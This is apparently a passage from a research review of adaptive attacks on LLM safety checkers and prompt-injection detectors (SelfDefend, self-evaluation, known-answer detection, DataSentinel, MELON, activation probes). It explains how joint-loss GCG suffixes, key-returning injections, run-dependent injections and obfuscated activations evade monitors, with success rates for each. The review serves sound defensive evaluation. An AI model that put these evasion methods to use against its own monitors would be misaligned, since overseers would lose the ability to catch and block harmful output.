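| Intent | RLbreaker | 83% | 2% | 2% |
| Intent | LLM-Fuzzer | 76% | 1% | 1% |

*SelfDefend* reports an average attack success rate of 19.3% against the direct checker and calls the robustness "encouraging". The average is the wrong summary because a real attacker would use whichever attack works. The best single attack succeeded 32% of the time. If the three tools ran on the same requests, the per-input rate (the share of requests on which at least one tool succeeded) is between 32% and 58%, depending on how much their successes overlapped. Against GCG, the direct checker let through about three-quarters of the requests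 that the generator answered. The per-input rate for the intent checker would be much better, between 4% and 7%.

In a third test, the developers attacked the checkers on their own, without a generator. GCG got past Llama Guard in 100% of cases, the method of Phute and colleagues in 99%, the direct checker in 8% and the intent checker in 9%. RLbreaker got past Llama Guard in 74% of cases and Phute's method in 82%, but never got past the direct or intent checker. Phute's team had reported attack success of "virtually 0" when nobody targeted the checker. The 99% applies to their checker alone, not to their whole defence, where the checker reads only the generator's answer and the attacker's text would have to reach it through that answer.

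The low attack success rates for SelfDefend's own checkers also call for caution. In the second test, GCG achieved joint success against the direct checker on 32% of requests, so the checker must have let at least 32% through. Fooling the checker alone should be easier than fooling both components with one prompt, yet the rate in the third test was only 8%. The developers also ran a tool that could see only the checker's replies and looked for distracting text to add to the request. It succeeded on 21% of requests with the direct checker and 17% with the intent checker, about twice GCG's rates, although GCG had access to the model's weights. When an attack with more access does worse, this often means that it was not working properly, which control experiments can test.

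The attack may have done badly against the intent checker partly because its objective was harder than necessary. The developers designed it to make the checker summarise the harmful request accurately and then answer "No", meaning that nothing was wrong. An attacker needs only the "No", and a checker that has just written down a plainly harmful aim is unlikely to give it. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar mistake in the test of the defence with a detector for each label, where the attack also tried to achieve more than it had to. The intent checker may still be the stronger of the two, but the paper describes no further attempt with an easier objective.

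## A self-evaluation defence tested with both kinds of attack

SelfDefend's adaptive tests covered only checkers that its developers had trained for the job. Brown and colleagues tested true self-checks. They first attacked the generator as if the checker did not exist, then built attacks to defeat both. Both kinds of attack used the same 100 harmful requests, so comparing the results shows how much of its near-perfect score the defence keeps when the attacker takes the checker into account.

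### Models, requests and scoring

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a widely used collection. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 write more than 200 harmless requests and picked 100 by hand. These were clearly innocent, such as how to brew coffee or plan a camping trip.

The generators were three small open models, Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The checkers were Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4, along with Llama Guard 2 and the moderation services of Azure, OpenAI and Perspective. In some tests, Vicuna and Llama 2 each served as its own checker. These checkers had no special training, only a prompt telling them to answer "safe" or "unsafe". They read the user's request, the generator's answer, or both.

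An attack counted as successful on a request if the checker let the answer through and the answer contained no words from a list of refusal words. All the success rates from this study are shares of the 100 harmful requests.

### An attack aimed only at the generator

In the first attack, the researchers used the gradient-based search GCG to find a *suffix*, a string of characters added to the end of a request. They trained one suffix for each generator and used it on every request. The suffix raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 4% to 95%, and the share that Llama 2 answered from 0% to 45%.

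Self-checking stopped the attack almost every time. With Vicuna as its own checker, the attack succeeded on 0% of requests when the checker read only inputs, 0% when it read only outputs and 3% when it read both. The corresponding figures for Llama 2 were 0%, 1% and 2%. The commercial services did far worse. When they read Vicuna's outputs, the attack succeeded on 86% of requests with OpenAI's service, 60% with Perspective and 56% with Azure.

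Brown and colleagues concluded that a suffix makes a model write harmful text without damaging its ability to recognise such text. But the search for suffixes had not yet been aimed at changing a checker's verdict.

### One suffix for two targets

GCG alters the suffix a little at a time to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far a model is from giving the output the attacker wants. For the generator, that output is the opening of a compliant answer. For the checker, it is the verdict "safe". One way to pursue both is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses:

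L = αL_G + βL_E

L_G is the generator's loss, and L_E is the loss of the checker, which the paper calls the evaluator. The weights α and β set how much each loss counts, and the researchers gave the generator's loss three times the weight of the checker's. Suppose a change to the suffix lowers the generator's loss by 0.2 and raises the checker's by 0.5. With weights of 3 and 1, the weighted sum falls by 0.1, so the change counts as an improvement, whereas with equal weights the sum would rise by 0.3 and the change would count as a setback.

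The researchers also tried optimising the whole suffix first against one component and then against the other. Their remaining method was to join two suffixes, one for each component.

The paper is unclear about how the joined suffixes were made. The text attributes the main results to concatenation, but according to the table's caption, the two halves were also optimised in turn. A separate table gives results for concatenation alone, but only for checkers that read both input and output. The table below follows the captions and gives the results for Vicuna as both generator and checker. Its last column is joint success divided by the generator's compliance rate.

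| Method | Checker reads | Generator complied | Joint success | Checker allowed, given compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined halves, optimised in turn | Input | 61% | 59% | 97% |
| Whole suffix, optimised in turn | Input | 40% | 18% | 45% |
| Weighted sum | Input | 81% | 57% | 70% |
| Plain joining | Both | 16% | 6% | 38% |
| Joined halves, optimised in turn | Both | 57% | 49% | 86% |
| Whole suffix, optimised in turn | Both | 30% | 2% | 7% |
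| Weighted sum | Both | 43% | 21% | 49% |

The attack that ignored the input checker had a 0% success rate, while the three that targeted it reached 59%, 18% and 57%. With 100 requests, the difference between 59% and 57% is too small to be meaningful, but 18% is clearly lower. If the researchers had tried only the method that reached 18%, they could have reported that their defence stopped more than four-fifths of adaptive attacks. While optimising in turn, they noticed that the suffix's success against the checker soon levelled off at about 25%. This early plateau did not show that no better suffix existed, and two other methods found one.

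The per-input rate across the three methods is at least 59%, and the published totals do not rule out 100%.

The generator and the input checker share weights, but their failures were roughly independent from one request to the next. The input checker passed 95%, 54% and 69% of all harmful requests under the three methods. Multiplying these rates by the generator's compliance rates gives 58%, 22% and 56%, very close to the joint success rates in the table. If shared weights fully explained the results, the two components should have failed on the same requests more often than chance would predict. Independence gave no protection because the suffix made each component fail so often. Shared weights may still have made such a suffix easier to find, but these figures do not measure that.

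Different weights in the sum could also have made the attack stronger. Against Llama 2 as an input checker, the attack got every harmful request past the checker, but the generator complied with only 27%, so an even heavier weight on the generator might have raised the overall success rate. With Vicuna, the generator complied with 81%, and the checker was the larger obstacle. The paper reports results for only one ratio of weights, which is unlikely to have been the best choice for both models.

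### Checkers that read only the answer

An output-only checker doesn't receive the user's message, so the researchers designed another attack that reached the checker through the generator's output. Vicuna's generator complied with 67 requests and its checker passed all 67 answers, which raised the joint success rate from 0% to 67%. Llama 2's generator complied with 23 requests and its checker blocked two of the answers, so its joint rate rose from 1% to 21%.

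The researchers had suggested that this position might be harder to attack. For Vicuna, it had the highest attack success rate of the three, even though they tried only one kind of attack on it and several on the others.

Results from the same experiment contradict Brown and colleagues' claim that success rates rose more for commercial services and Llama Guard 2 than for their own defence. When the attack was aimed at the checker, success rose by 67 points against Vicuna's output-only self-check and by 8 against Azure, and it fell against OpenAI and Perspective. The attack's success rate against Vicuna's self-check was no lower than against OpenAI's service, at 67%, and higher than against Azure (64%) or Perspective (51%). The comparison is not quite fair to Vicuna, though. The generator's results are identical in all four cases, which suggests that the commercial services faced an attack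 made for Vicuna's checker rather than for them.

### Is it still better than no checker?

Brown and colleagues stress that every adaptive attack succeeded less often than attacks on an undefended generator. This is true of their self-checks, where the highest joint success rate for Vicuna was 67%, compared with 95% undefended. A developer who adds the checker makes the attack harder but has to run one more prompt.

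But this is a low bar, because a checker that can only block answers can't make a given input more successful. It is more useful to measure how much the checker reduces attacks' success, and for Llama 2 that depends on the baseline used for comparison.

The researchers made three joined suffixes for Llama 2 from different pairs and tested them on a checker that read both input and output. Joint success was 44%, 35% and 20%. The best result is one point below the 45% that the paper gives for undefended Llama 2. However, the generator complied with 66% of requests under that same suffix, so an attacker could get more than 45% from the undefended model. The fair comparison is therefore between 66% and 44%, which means the checker stopped a third of the successful attacks. The spread among the three suffixes also shows how much success depends on luck in the search, and an attacker who can train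 several will keep the best one.

A developer would most want to rely on the near-zero rates, but none of them held in the positions where the researchers ran their best attacks. In the introduction, the researchers report the fall from 95% to 0% for Vicuna but mention only in general terms that the checker can be attacked. They concede in the limitations section that their attacks are "not the strongest possible attacks" and were meant only to show that the defence does not make matters worse. The adaptive figures are therefore better read as the result of a first serious attempt than as the defence's true failure rate.

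### Harmless requests with the suffix attached

The researchers also tested whether the input checkers flagged the 100 harmless requests. They tried each request on its own, with the meaningless placeholder that GCG starts its search from, and with a suffix optimised against Vicuna. The last column below gives the share of harmful requests with an optimised suffix that the same checkers flagged.

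| Checker | Harmless, no suffix | Harmless, placeholder | Harmless, optimised suffix | Harmful, optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 0% | 88% | 92% |
| Perspective | 1% | 19% | 100% | 83% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 69% | 7% |
| Azure | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3% |

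The paper reports the last column as F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct. When every item in the test is harmful, no alarm can be false, so an F1 score of F corresponds to a detection rate of F / (2 − F). Azure's score of 5.83%, for example, corresponds to a detection rate of 3%.

Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 flagged every request that carried the optimised suffix, whether the request was harmful or harmless. They would have detected the attack just as perfectly if they had ignored the request and reacted only to the strange text after it. Vicuna also flagged 91% of harmless requests that carried only the placeholder.

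That can't be the full explanation of how the checkers work, because without a suffix all three flagged every harmful request and almost no harmless ones, so they could recognise harmful requests from their content. The test can't show that they still did so once the suffix was added, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that a suffix leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. GPT-4 is the best evidence for their view, but with a suffix added it still separated the two kinds of request poorly, flagging 99% of the harmful ones and 68% of the harmless ones.

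Brown and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a checker should do with a harmless request carrying a suffix that makes other requests dangerous. This is a reasonable point, since few honest users will type such a suffix and blocking it is useful. But an attacker can change how the checker reacts. The suffixes from the joint attacks were also optimised strings of odd characters, yet one of them got 95% of harmful requests past Vicuna. An attacker can also avoid odd-looking text by writing the jailbreak in ordinary prose.

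The figures for OpenAI and Azure do not fit together. It is hard to see why Azure would flag every harmless request with a suffix but only 3% of the harmful ones. The two tests may have used different suffixes, or one of the tables may contain an error, so drawing any conclusion from those two rows would be unwise.

The false positive rate is low on requests without a suffix, but the harmless requests were easy to classify. A self-check can also perform badly in ordinary use. *SafeInt* (2025) tested a related defence, Self-Examination, on MT-Bench, which consists of conversational tasks that a model scores out of ten. Vicuna's score fell from 5.21 to 5.03, but Llama 2's fell from 5.80 to 1.61, probably because the checker blocked many good answers.

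### Limits of the test

Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the pipeline without limit but cannot see the model's weights, yet they build their suffixes with GCG, which needs the weights. An attacker could still do this with Vicuna or Llama 2 by downloading the model, preparing a suffix in private and trying it on the deployed system, but not with a closed model such as GPT-4. When GPT-4 checked Vicuna's inputs and outputs together, joint success was 1%, 1% and 10% under the three optimised attacks. The researchers appear to have reused suffixes made for Vicuna, so these figures describe a transferred attack and are little evidence of how GPT-4 would have fared against one aimed at it.

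Each suffix also had to work on every request. The researchers trained the joint suffixes on 100 other harmful instructions, and each suffix took about four hours on one GPU. Someone who cares about a single forbidden question could tune the suffix to that question.

All the attacks belonged to one family, and a checker that resists one family can be weak against another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed a separate guard model around Vicuna 7B. A genetic search succeeded on 3% of requests, but an attack in which a model rewrote its own prompts succeeded on 19%, with a thirtieth of the search budget. *AISafetyLab* (2025) found something similar for a self-evaluation defence on Vicuna. The defence was among the best of the many compared, yet one attack based on nested fiction still succeeded more than 40% of the time, although many of the answers were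 just stories.

That last qualification also applies to Brown's figures, because checking for refusal words doesn't distinguish a dangerous answer from a useless one. In one set of tests in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), GCG scored 93.3% by refusal words and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the answers. The gap can be much wider for other attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by a model scorer for requests in less common languages.

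This matters most for the output-only result. The paper's example of a successful attack on that checker begins with a warning that the act is illegal, then gives two steps too vague to help anyone. If many of Vicuna's 67 answers were like this, the checker was partly right to classify them as safe. The rise from 0% is probably too large for scoring alone to explain, since the same word list produced the 0%, but the true rate of harmful answers was probably lower than 67%.

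### Later self-checks on newer models

The closest later test is of *SelfGrader*, an input-only defence from 2026 that by default uses the generator as its own checker. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, replaced the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict with a grade. The model reads the request under two prompts, one asking how malicious it is and the other how benign, each on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. The prompts include graded examples. The defence doesn't wait for the model to write a number. It takes the probability that the model assigns to each possible grade and works out an average, after discarding the least likely grades. With m as the malicious grade and b as the benign one, the score is

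s = ½m + ½(100 − b)

and the defence blocks the request if s is above 50.

On Llama 3 8B, jailbreaks from six collections succeeded in an average of 9.98% of attempts without a checker and 0.11% with this one. This checker wrongly blocked an average of 1.92% of harmless requests, and 6.3% in a collection chosen to look suspicious. None of these collections includes harmless requests with a suffix added, which Brown tested.

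The developers then gave three automated attack tools feedback from the whole pipeline. Success rates on Llama 3 were 6% for TAP, 2% for LLM-Fuzzer and 0% for X-Teaming, a tool that works over several turns of conversation. Without the checker, the same tools reached 14%, 49% and 91%. The results with the checker are good, and better than SelfDefend's against the same tools, but these are generic optimised attacks that make no use of how the grading works.

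Another test did target the grading, but it could not have revealed much. Zhang and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the checker output 0, then added it to existing jailbreak prompts written by people. None of the prompts got through. However, the suffix was aimed at the checker alone, and its objective did not match the defence. An attacker needs a low malicious grade and a high benign one, but a grade of 0 under the second prompt means that the request is not benign at all. Even a suffix that drove both grades to 0 would only lower the score to 50, which is the blocking threshold.

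Other signs also suggest that this attack was not working. Against Llama Guard, the prompts got past the checker 56.2% of the time without a suffix and 47.1% of the time with a suffix meant to help them. The developers acknowledge that the suffixes added little, and suggest that the checker's long prompt diluted their effect. An attacker who knew the defence would search for suffixes with that prompt in place.

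For the newest model in the study, Qwen3.5 9B, the attack success rates show almost nothing about the checker, because even with no defence the six collections succeeded on an average of only 0.11% of attempts and the GCG prompts never succeeded. The checker blocked every one of these prompts, which is some evidence that it recognises known attacks, but the developers report no adaptive test on this model.

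Repeating Brown's experiment unchanged on current models might therefore be a waste of effort. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly against GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the attack succeeded on only 4.0% of AdvBench requests. If such a model were given a self-check, GCG would have a low joint success rate even if the checker did nothing. A useful repeat would need an attack that still works on the generator.

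McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, did find a rise as steep as Brown's, using a newer generator and a different attack. They put prompted checkers before and after Qwen3 14B, though the checkers were copies of another model, Gemma 2, rather than of the generator. Attacks that ignored the checkers succeeded on 0% of clearly harmful requests, while one that targeted them succeeded on 71%.

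## Checks that rely on a hidden answer or a hidden second run

The checkers described so far give a verdict on a text. In some other defences against prompt injection, the developer has a model do something simple while it reads the untrusted text, and looks for signs that the text has changed what the model does. These defences depend on something the attacker can't see, such as a random key or an extra run of the model.

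### Known-answer detection

In *known-answer detection*, the developer picks a random string, the key, and instructs the checker to repeat it once and ignore the untrusted text that follows, such as an email or a web page. If the text is harmless, the checker has only one instruction to follow and returns the key. If the text contains an injected instruction, the checker may follow that instead and return something else. The defence flags the text if the key is missing from the checker's output and otherwise lets it through. An attacker can't simply write the key into the text, because the developer picks it at random.

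Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, tested the method with GPT-4, now long superseded, as both generator and checker. They paired each of seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, as the user's task with each of the seven as the attacker's. Against a static attack that combined several known tricks, the check missed 0% to 12% of attacked texts, depending on the user's task. It wrongly flagged 7% of clean texts on one task and none on the other six.

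The check did worse against some of the simpler attacks that make up the combined one. When the user wanted grammar corrected and the attacker wanted sentiment analysis (labelling a text as positive or negative), the check missed 86% of the texts from one of these attacks. GPT-4 then did the attacker's task correctly on 88% of the texts the check missed.

The 88% figure shows that a text too weak to divert the model during the check can still divert it afterwards. The check tests whether a text can distract the model from repeating a key, and distracting it from correcting grammar may be easier. Liu and colleagues left adaptive attacks on the method to future work.

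### A checker trained to be diverted

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, tried to reduce the misses by training the checker to be more vulnerable to injection. When the checker obeys an injected instruction, it tends to drop the key, and it does no damage because it never carries out the user's task. The training alternated between two steps.

In the first step, a simulated attacker uses the gradient-based search GCG to find a string to place before the injected instruction. The search tries to lower the sum

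ℓ(key, checker's output) + α × ℓ(attacker's answer, generator's output)

Each ℓ is a loss, as in Brown's weighted sum, and α sets the balance between the two. When the sum is low, the checker returns the key and the generator obeys the attacker. In the second step, the developers adjust the checker so that it stops returning the key on these texts but still returns it on clean ones. They ran three rounds in about three hours on one GPU. This produced a dedicated checker based on Mistral 7B, which was no longer a copy of the generator.

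The developers tried nine existing attacks, with 35,700 contaminated texts in all. The trained checker missed at most 7% of the contaminated texts for any pairing of tasks, and usually none. It flagged at most 1% of clean texts.

They also built three adaptive attacks in which the attacker knows everything except the key. The trained checker caught every text from the two handwritten attacks. The third attack used GCG to optimise the whole text against the checker and the generator together, with stand-in keys in place of the real one. The attacker's task was always sentiment analysis. The checker missed 0% to 6% of these texts when the user's task was different, and 87% when it was also sentiment analysis.

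Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker who only wants to change the answer to the user's own task doesn't need to inject an instruction. Misleading data is enough, and it gives the checker no competing instruction to follow. This is a serious gap, because a spammer who wants a filter to label a message as harmless is in this position.

The low figures on the other six tasks are also somewhat doubtful. The search aimed for an output that matched the key exactly, although the defence only requires the output to contain the key. The developers concede that this stricter aim may have weakened the attack. The search also ran for 50 steps, whereas the original GCG takes 500, according to Nasr and colleagues.

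A developer might prefer the opposite design and use a model trained to resist injection as both generator and checker. Liu and colleagues tested this with two such models, using hate speech detection as the user's task. The optimised attack got 99% of texts past one model's check and 95% past the other's, but the generator then carried out the attacker's task on only 5% and 4% of these. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the generator rather than the check. Even when the attacker's task failed, the attack could still do harm. It lowered the models' accuracy on the user's task from 65% to 45% and from 70% to 50%.

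### Two ways to miss an attack

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, set out what known-answer detection requires of the checker. When a text contains an injected instruction, two conditions should hold:

1. The checker does not follow the developer's instruction to repeat the key.
2. The checker follows the injected instruction and produces the output it calls for.

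Both conditions can hold only if the two instructions lead to different outputs. They do in an ordinary attack, since someone who wants a model to forward an email has no reason to make it print a random string. But the attacker writes the injected instruction and can choose one that leads the checker to return the key.

Let ε₁ be the probability that the checker follows the developer's instruction even though the text is contaminated, and ε₂ the probability that it follows the injected one. Let I be 1 if following the injected instruction produces the key, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a miss is then

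P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂ × I

The miss rate is ε₁ against an ordinary attack, where I is 0, and ε₁ + ε₂ against an attack designed to return the key, where I is 1.

Suppose an untrained checker follows the developer's instruction on 20% of contaminated texts, the injected instruction on 50%, and neither on 30%. After training, these shares become 1%, 95% and 4%. The miss rate against ordinary attacks falls from 20% to 1%, but against the adaptive attack it rises from 70% to 96%. A developer who tests only with ordinary attacks will see a large improvement.

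The formula doesn't make this trade-off inevitable. Training could lower ε₁ by teaching the checker to print nonsense whenever its input contains an injected instruction, which would leave ε₂ low as well. It therefore takes an experiment to find out whether DataSentinel's training produced a checker that obeys injected instructions.

Choudhary and colleagues tested this with 500 different keys. Their injected instruction told the checker to return the key and then add a particular word. The developer's instruction didn't mention that word, so a checker that followed only the developer's instruction would have left it out. The trained checker returned both the key and the word in 94.8% of cases, which puts ε₂ at about 0.95 for this injected instruction.

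### The same checker under a different attack

The researchers then hand-wrote an attack that leads the checker to return the key during the check, but leads the generator to do what the attacker wants during the real task. The attacker knows the wording of the developer's instruction but not the key, and needs neither the models' weights nor an automated search.

The table compares DataSentinel's checker with the same model before training. The ordinary attack is the static combination from the 2023 benchmark. The first column gives the kind of text for clean texts and the attacker's task for attacks. Inference here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

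| Task | Clean text flagged, untrained | Clean text flagged, trained | Ordinary attack missed, untrained | Ordinary attack missed, trained | Adaptive attack missed, untrained | Adaptive attack missed, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | 82.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 98.7% |
| Grammar correction | 81.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 97.5% |
| Spam detection | 79.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 95.0% |
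| Sentiment analysis | 85.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 93.7% |
| Duplicate detection | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 88.2% |
| Inference | 97.0% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 87.3% |
| Summarisation | 92.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 46.5% |

DataSentinel's developers had reported almost no misses. Against this attack, their checker detected 53.5% of texts on summarisation and between 1.33% and 12.67% on the six other tasks. It may have done better on summarisation because that was the only task the developers had used in training. They had conceded an exception for cases where the user and the attacker want the same thing, but that can't explain the low rates on the other tasks. The 600 texts for each task appear to come from pairing it with the six others, so there were no such cases.

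Choudhary and colleagues conclude that DataSentinel's training does not improve robustness, and point out that the untrained model missed far fewer of the adaptive texts. That comparison is unfair because the untrained model also flagged at least 79% of clean texts, and a checker that hardly ever returns the key will miss few attacks. (The DataSentinel paper reports that an untrained checker flagged only 1% to 10% of clean texts, so the two teams may have used different versions of the model.) It is fairer to say that training turned a useless detector into one that works very well against non-adaptive attacks but badly against adaptive ones.

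For joint success, a text must get past the checker and also make the generator carry out the attacker's task. The researchers passed the same texts to four generators: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1. They scored each answer by how well it completed the attacker's task, and gave a zero if the checker had flagged the text. The highest score was 88.8%, for Claude Sonnet 4 with sentiment analysis as the attacker's task. Its score was 93.8% without the checker and 96.0% when the researchers asked for the same task directly. The checker helped more with summarisation, roughly halving GPT-4.1's score from 22.5% to 11.5%.

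A single text defeated both the generator and the checker because both models read the attacker's words and followed them. Shared weights can't explain this, since the generators came from four companies, none of which made the checker.

Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their attack resembles one of the handwritten attacks in the DataSentinel paper, which the trained checker caught every time. The later attack used different wording and left out the harmless document in which an attacker would normally hide the instruction. Neither paper shows which change mattered. The DataSentinel developers understood their own defence and had the right idea for an attack, but their test still found no misses. A single wording of a handwritten attack is a very small sample of what an attacker could write.

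### Where the key needs to be hidden

In known-answer detection, the developer puts a secret key in the same prompt as the attacker's text, and the checker supplies the key. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, because the text only has to make the checker copy it from the prompt. The key therefore doesn't work like a password, which the person logging in has to supply. To prevent this attack, the key would have to be hidden from the model that reads the attacker's instructions.

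On six of the seven tasks, an attacker without the key already got at least 87% of texts past the checker. Giving the attacker the key could therefore raise the miss rate on those tasks by at most about 13 percentage points.

Choudhary and colleagues consider three repairs and expect little from any of them:

- The developer could train the checker on attacks that return the key. There are endless ways to phrase such an attack, and the checker would have to obey injected instructions in general while refusing the ones that concern the key.
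- The developer could keep the wording of the check secret. An attacker can still write a text that has one effect when the prompt asks for a fixed answer and another when it asks for real work on the document.
- The developer could check every slice of the text separately, in the hope that one slice contains a plain injected instruction. This is expensive for long documents, and the attacker can avoid including such a slice.

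The paper doesn't report training a repaired checker, so it leaves these arguments untested. The first is weaker than it looks, because DataSentinel's training did stop the earlier handwritten version. The developer still has to show that a repaired checker resists wordings it wasn't trained on.

The researchers would rather drop the second condition, so that the checker simply classifies texts as clean or contaminated. That removes the weakness this attack exploits, but DataSentinel's developers had a practical reason for choosing the hidden key, because the classifiers they tested flagged many clean texts. When they asked an untrained Mistral 7B directly whether a text contained injected instructions, it flagged between 89% and 100% of clean texts. A version trained as a classifier against simulated adaptive attacks still flagged 30% to 72%. Stronger models may do much better.

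Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel differently, by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prefixes that would turn sentiment analysis into spam detection, or the reverse. The prefixes got past the defence in every case, and accuracy on the attacker's task was over 80% in both directions, about the same as with no defence.

The successful prefix they print doesn't mention a key and doesn't depend on whether a check is running. It makes the attacker's task the main one and treats the user's as a secondary step that informs the answer. If the checker still returned the key, it was presumably following the developer's instruction. This is the first kind of error, which training had apparently reduced to almost nothing. But its rate, ε₁, depends on the text being checked, and an attacker can search for texts that raise it. A repair that addressed only ε₂ would not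 have prevented this.

### MELON's second run

*MELON* (2025) describes a defence for agents, models that can call tools to read files, send messages or make payments. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise new emails, and one of the emails tells it to forward a private file. MELON runs the agent a second time with the same emails but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If the agent tries to forward the file in both runs, the instruction must have come from the emails, because the second run doesn't include the user's request.

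The defence keeps a list of every tool call from the second run. At each step it compares the agent's new calls in the first run with that list, and reports an attack if

sim(c, h) > θ

for any new call c and any listed call h, where sim measures how similar two calls are and θ is a threshold. Because the list includes calls from earlier steps, the agent needn't make the suspicious call at the same moment in both runs. The developers also put all the tool outputs into one block and add two worked examples, to keep the model on the neutral task unless an injected instruction diverts it.

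MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral task in place of the user's request, and it flags an attack if both runs make the same tool call. This assumes that an injected instruction produces the same call whether or not the user's request is present. The attacker can't see the second run, but the model reads the attacker's text there together with the neutral task, so the text can have a different effect. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the harmful call in the real run but not in the second.

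Nasr and colleagues tested MELON with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. In their automated search, a language model proposes injected texts and improves the promising ones. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the defence. With full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it soon found texts whose effect depended on which run was under way, and succeeded in 95%. Participants in a competition also produced 69 successful injections, which is a count rather than a success rate.

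The 76% success rate needs explaining, because an attacker who doesn't know about the second run has no reason to write a text that has a different effect in it. Nasr's team attribute these successes to chance. An agent's response can change with small differences in its prompt, and some injected texts happen to work only alongside a real request. The search tried many texts and needed only one that worked, so the 76% is not the chance that a random text would succeed.

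A tester can estimate how much of a defence's strength comes from secrecy by comparing how often it stops uninformed and informed attackers. MELON stopped 24% of attacks by an uninformed attacker and 5% by an informed one. If the informed attacker can also do everything the uninformed one did, then about four-fifths of the protection in the first test depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence. Since anyone can read the paper, a developer should base plans on the 5% rate.

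The estimate is rough, because two runs of the same search can differ by chance. It also combines the effects of several kinds of knowledge, since the informed attacker knew about the second run, the neutral task and the comparison of tool calls. Testing an attacker who knows about the second run, but not what the neutral task says, would show whether a private neutral task is worth writing. The uninformed test is useful on its own only when the attack succeeds. A 76% success rate is enough to reject the defence, but a rate near zero would not have shown whether an informed attacker could succeed.

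## Checks that read the model's internal activations

DataSentinel and MELON failed because a model read the attacker's text and followed the instructions in it. Another kind of self-check passes activations that the generator has already computed to a small classifier called a *probe*, without giving the model an extra task.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and its activations at each layer are a long list of numbers for every token. To build a probe, a developer runs the model on texts labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations at one layer, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight for each number in the list. If x_j is the list for token j, n is the number of tokens and w is the list of weights, the score is

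s = b + (1/n) × Σ_j (w · x_j)

where b is a constant. The defence blocks the request if s is above a threshold, which the developer chooses by deciding how many false alarms to accept.

The check needs little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, while adding almost no compute.

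A probe returns a number, so an attacker has no second prompt to reinterpret and no written verdict to influence. But the activations depend on every token the model has read, including the attacker's, so the attacker's text can still affect that number.

Sometimes an attacker can exploit this without any search. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short harmful requests, but 99% of those placed in very long prompts made up mostly of code, because the harmless tokens dominated the average. The probe they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3% of the long prompts.

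### Harmful answers with harmless-looking activations

An adaptive attacker needs an input that makes the generator give the harmful answer while its activations stay in the range that the detector accepts. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, write this as a sum to minimise:

L_behaviour(M(x)) + λ × L_detector(R(x))

M(x) and R(x) are the model's output and activations on input x. The sum has the same form as Brown's joint loss, but uses the detector's score instead of a prompted checker's verdict. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

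Both terms can be small only if the model can produce the harmful answer from more than one pattern of activations. The attacker can then look for a pattern that the probe doesn't detect. If harmful answers came only from activations pointing in one direction, a probe that read that direction would catch them all.

Bailey and colleagues looked for such patterns mainly in Llama 3 8B, now an old model. They tested linear and nonlinear probes, and anomaly detectors, which learn what harmless activations look like and flag anything unusual. Some detectors read the activations at the end of the prompt, and others read them throughout the answer. They set each threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless texts. For the median type of ordinary jailbreak, the better probes caught more than 90% of attacks, although their training data contained no jailbreaks.

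The researchers then attacked the detectors directly. Their strongest attack added 16 lists of numbers at the point where the model converts words into numbers, and these lists did not have to correspond to any words. This often cut the share of attacks caught from 100% to 0%, while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time. In those cases, joint success was also about 90%.

An attack with real text did less well. It was tried on only 20 requests, with a separate suffix for each, and needed the model's output probabilities and the detector's score, but no gradients. It evaded every probe to some extent, but didn't fully evade those that read the answer. The model also complied less often. The researchers first tried GCG, which failed. They succeeded only with long runs of a search that could also add and delete tokens.

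An attacker may not need to know which detector is in use. Suffixes tuned against a linear probe also fooled nonlinear ones. Suffixes tuned against an anomaly detector fooled probes that read the prompt, probably because an input must produce activations close to harmless ones to get past an anomaly detector, and such activations usually fall on the harmless side of a probe's boundary too. However, suffixes tuned against probes did not fool the anomaly detectors.

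Bailey and colleagues also let the defender respond to each attack by retraining the probe on all the suffixes so far, and then built a new attack. The retrained probe caught every earlier suffix, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker could still find a new one that worked.

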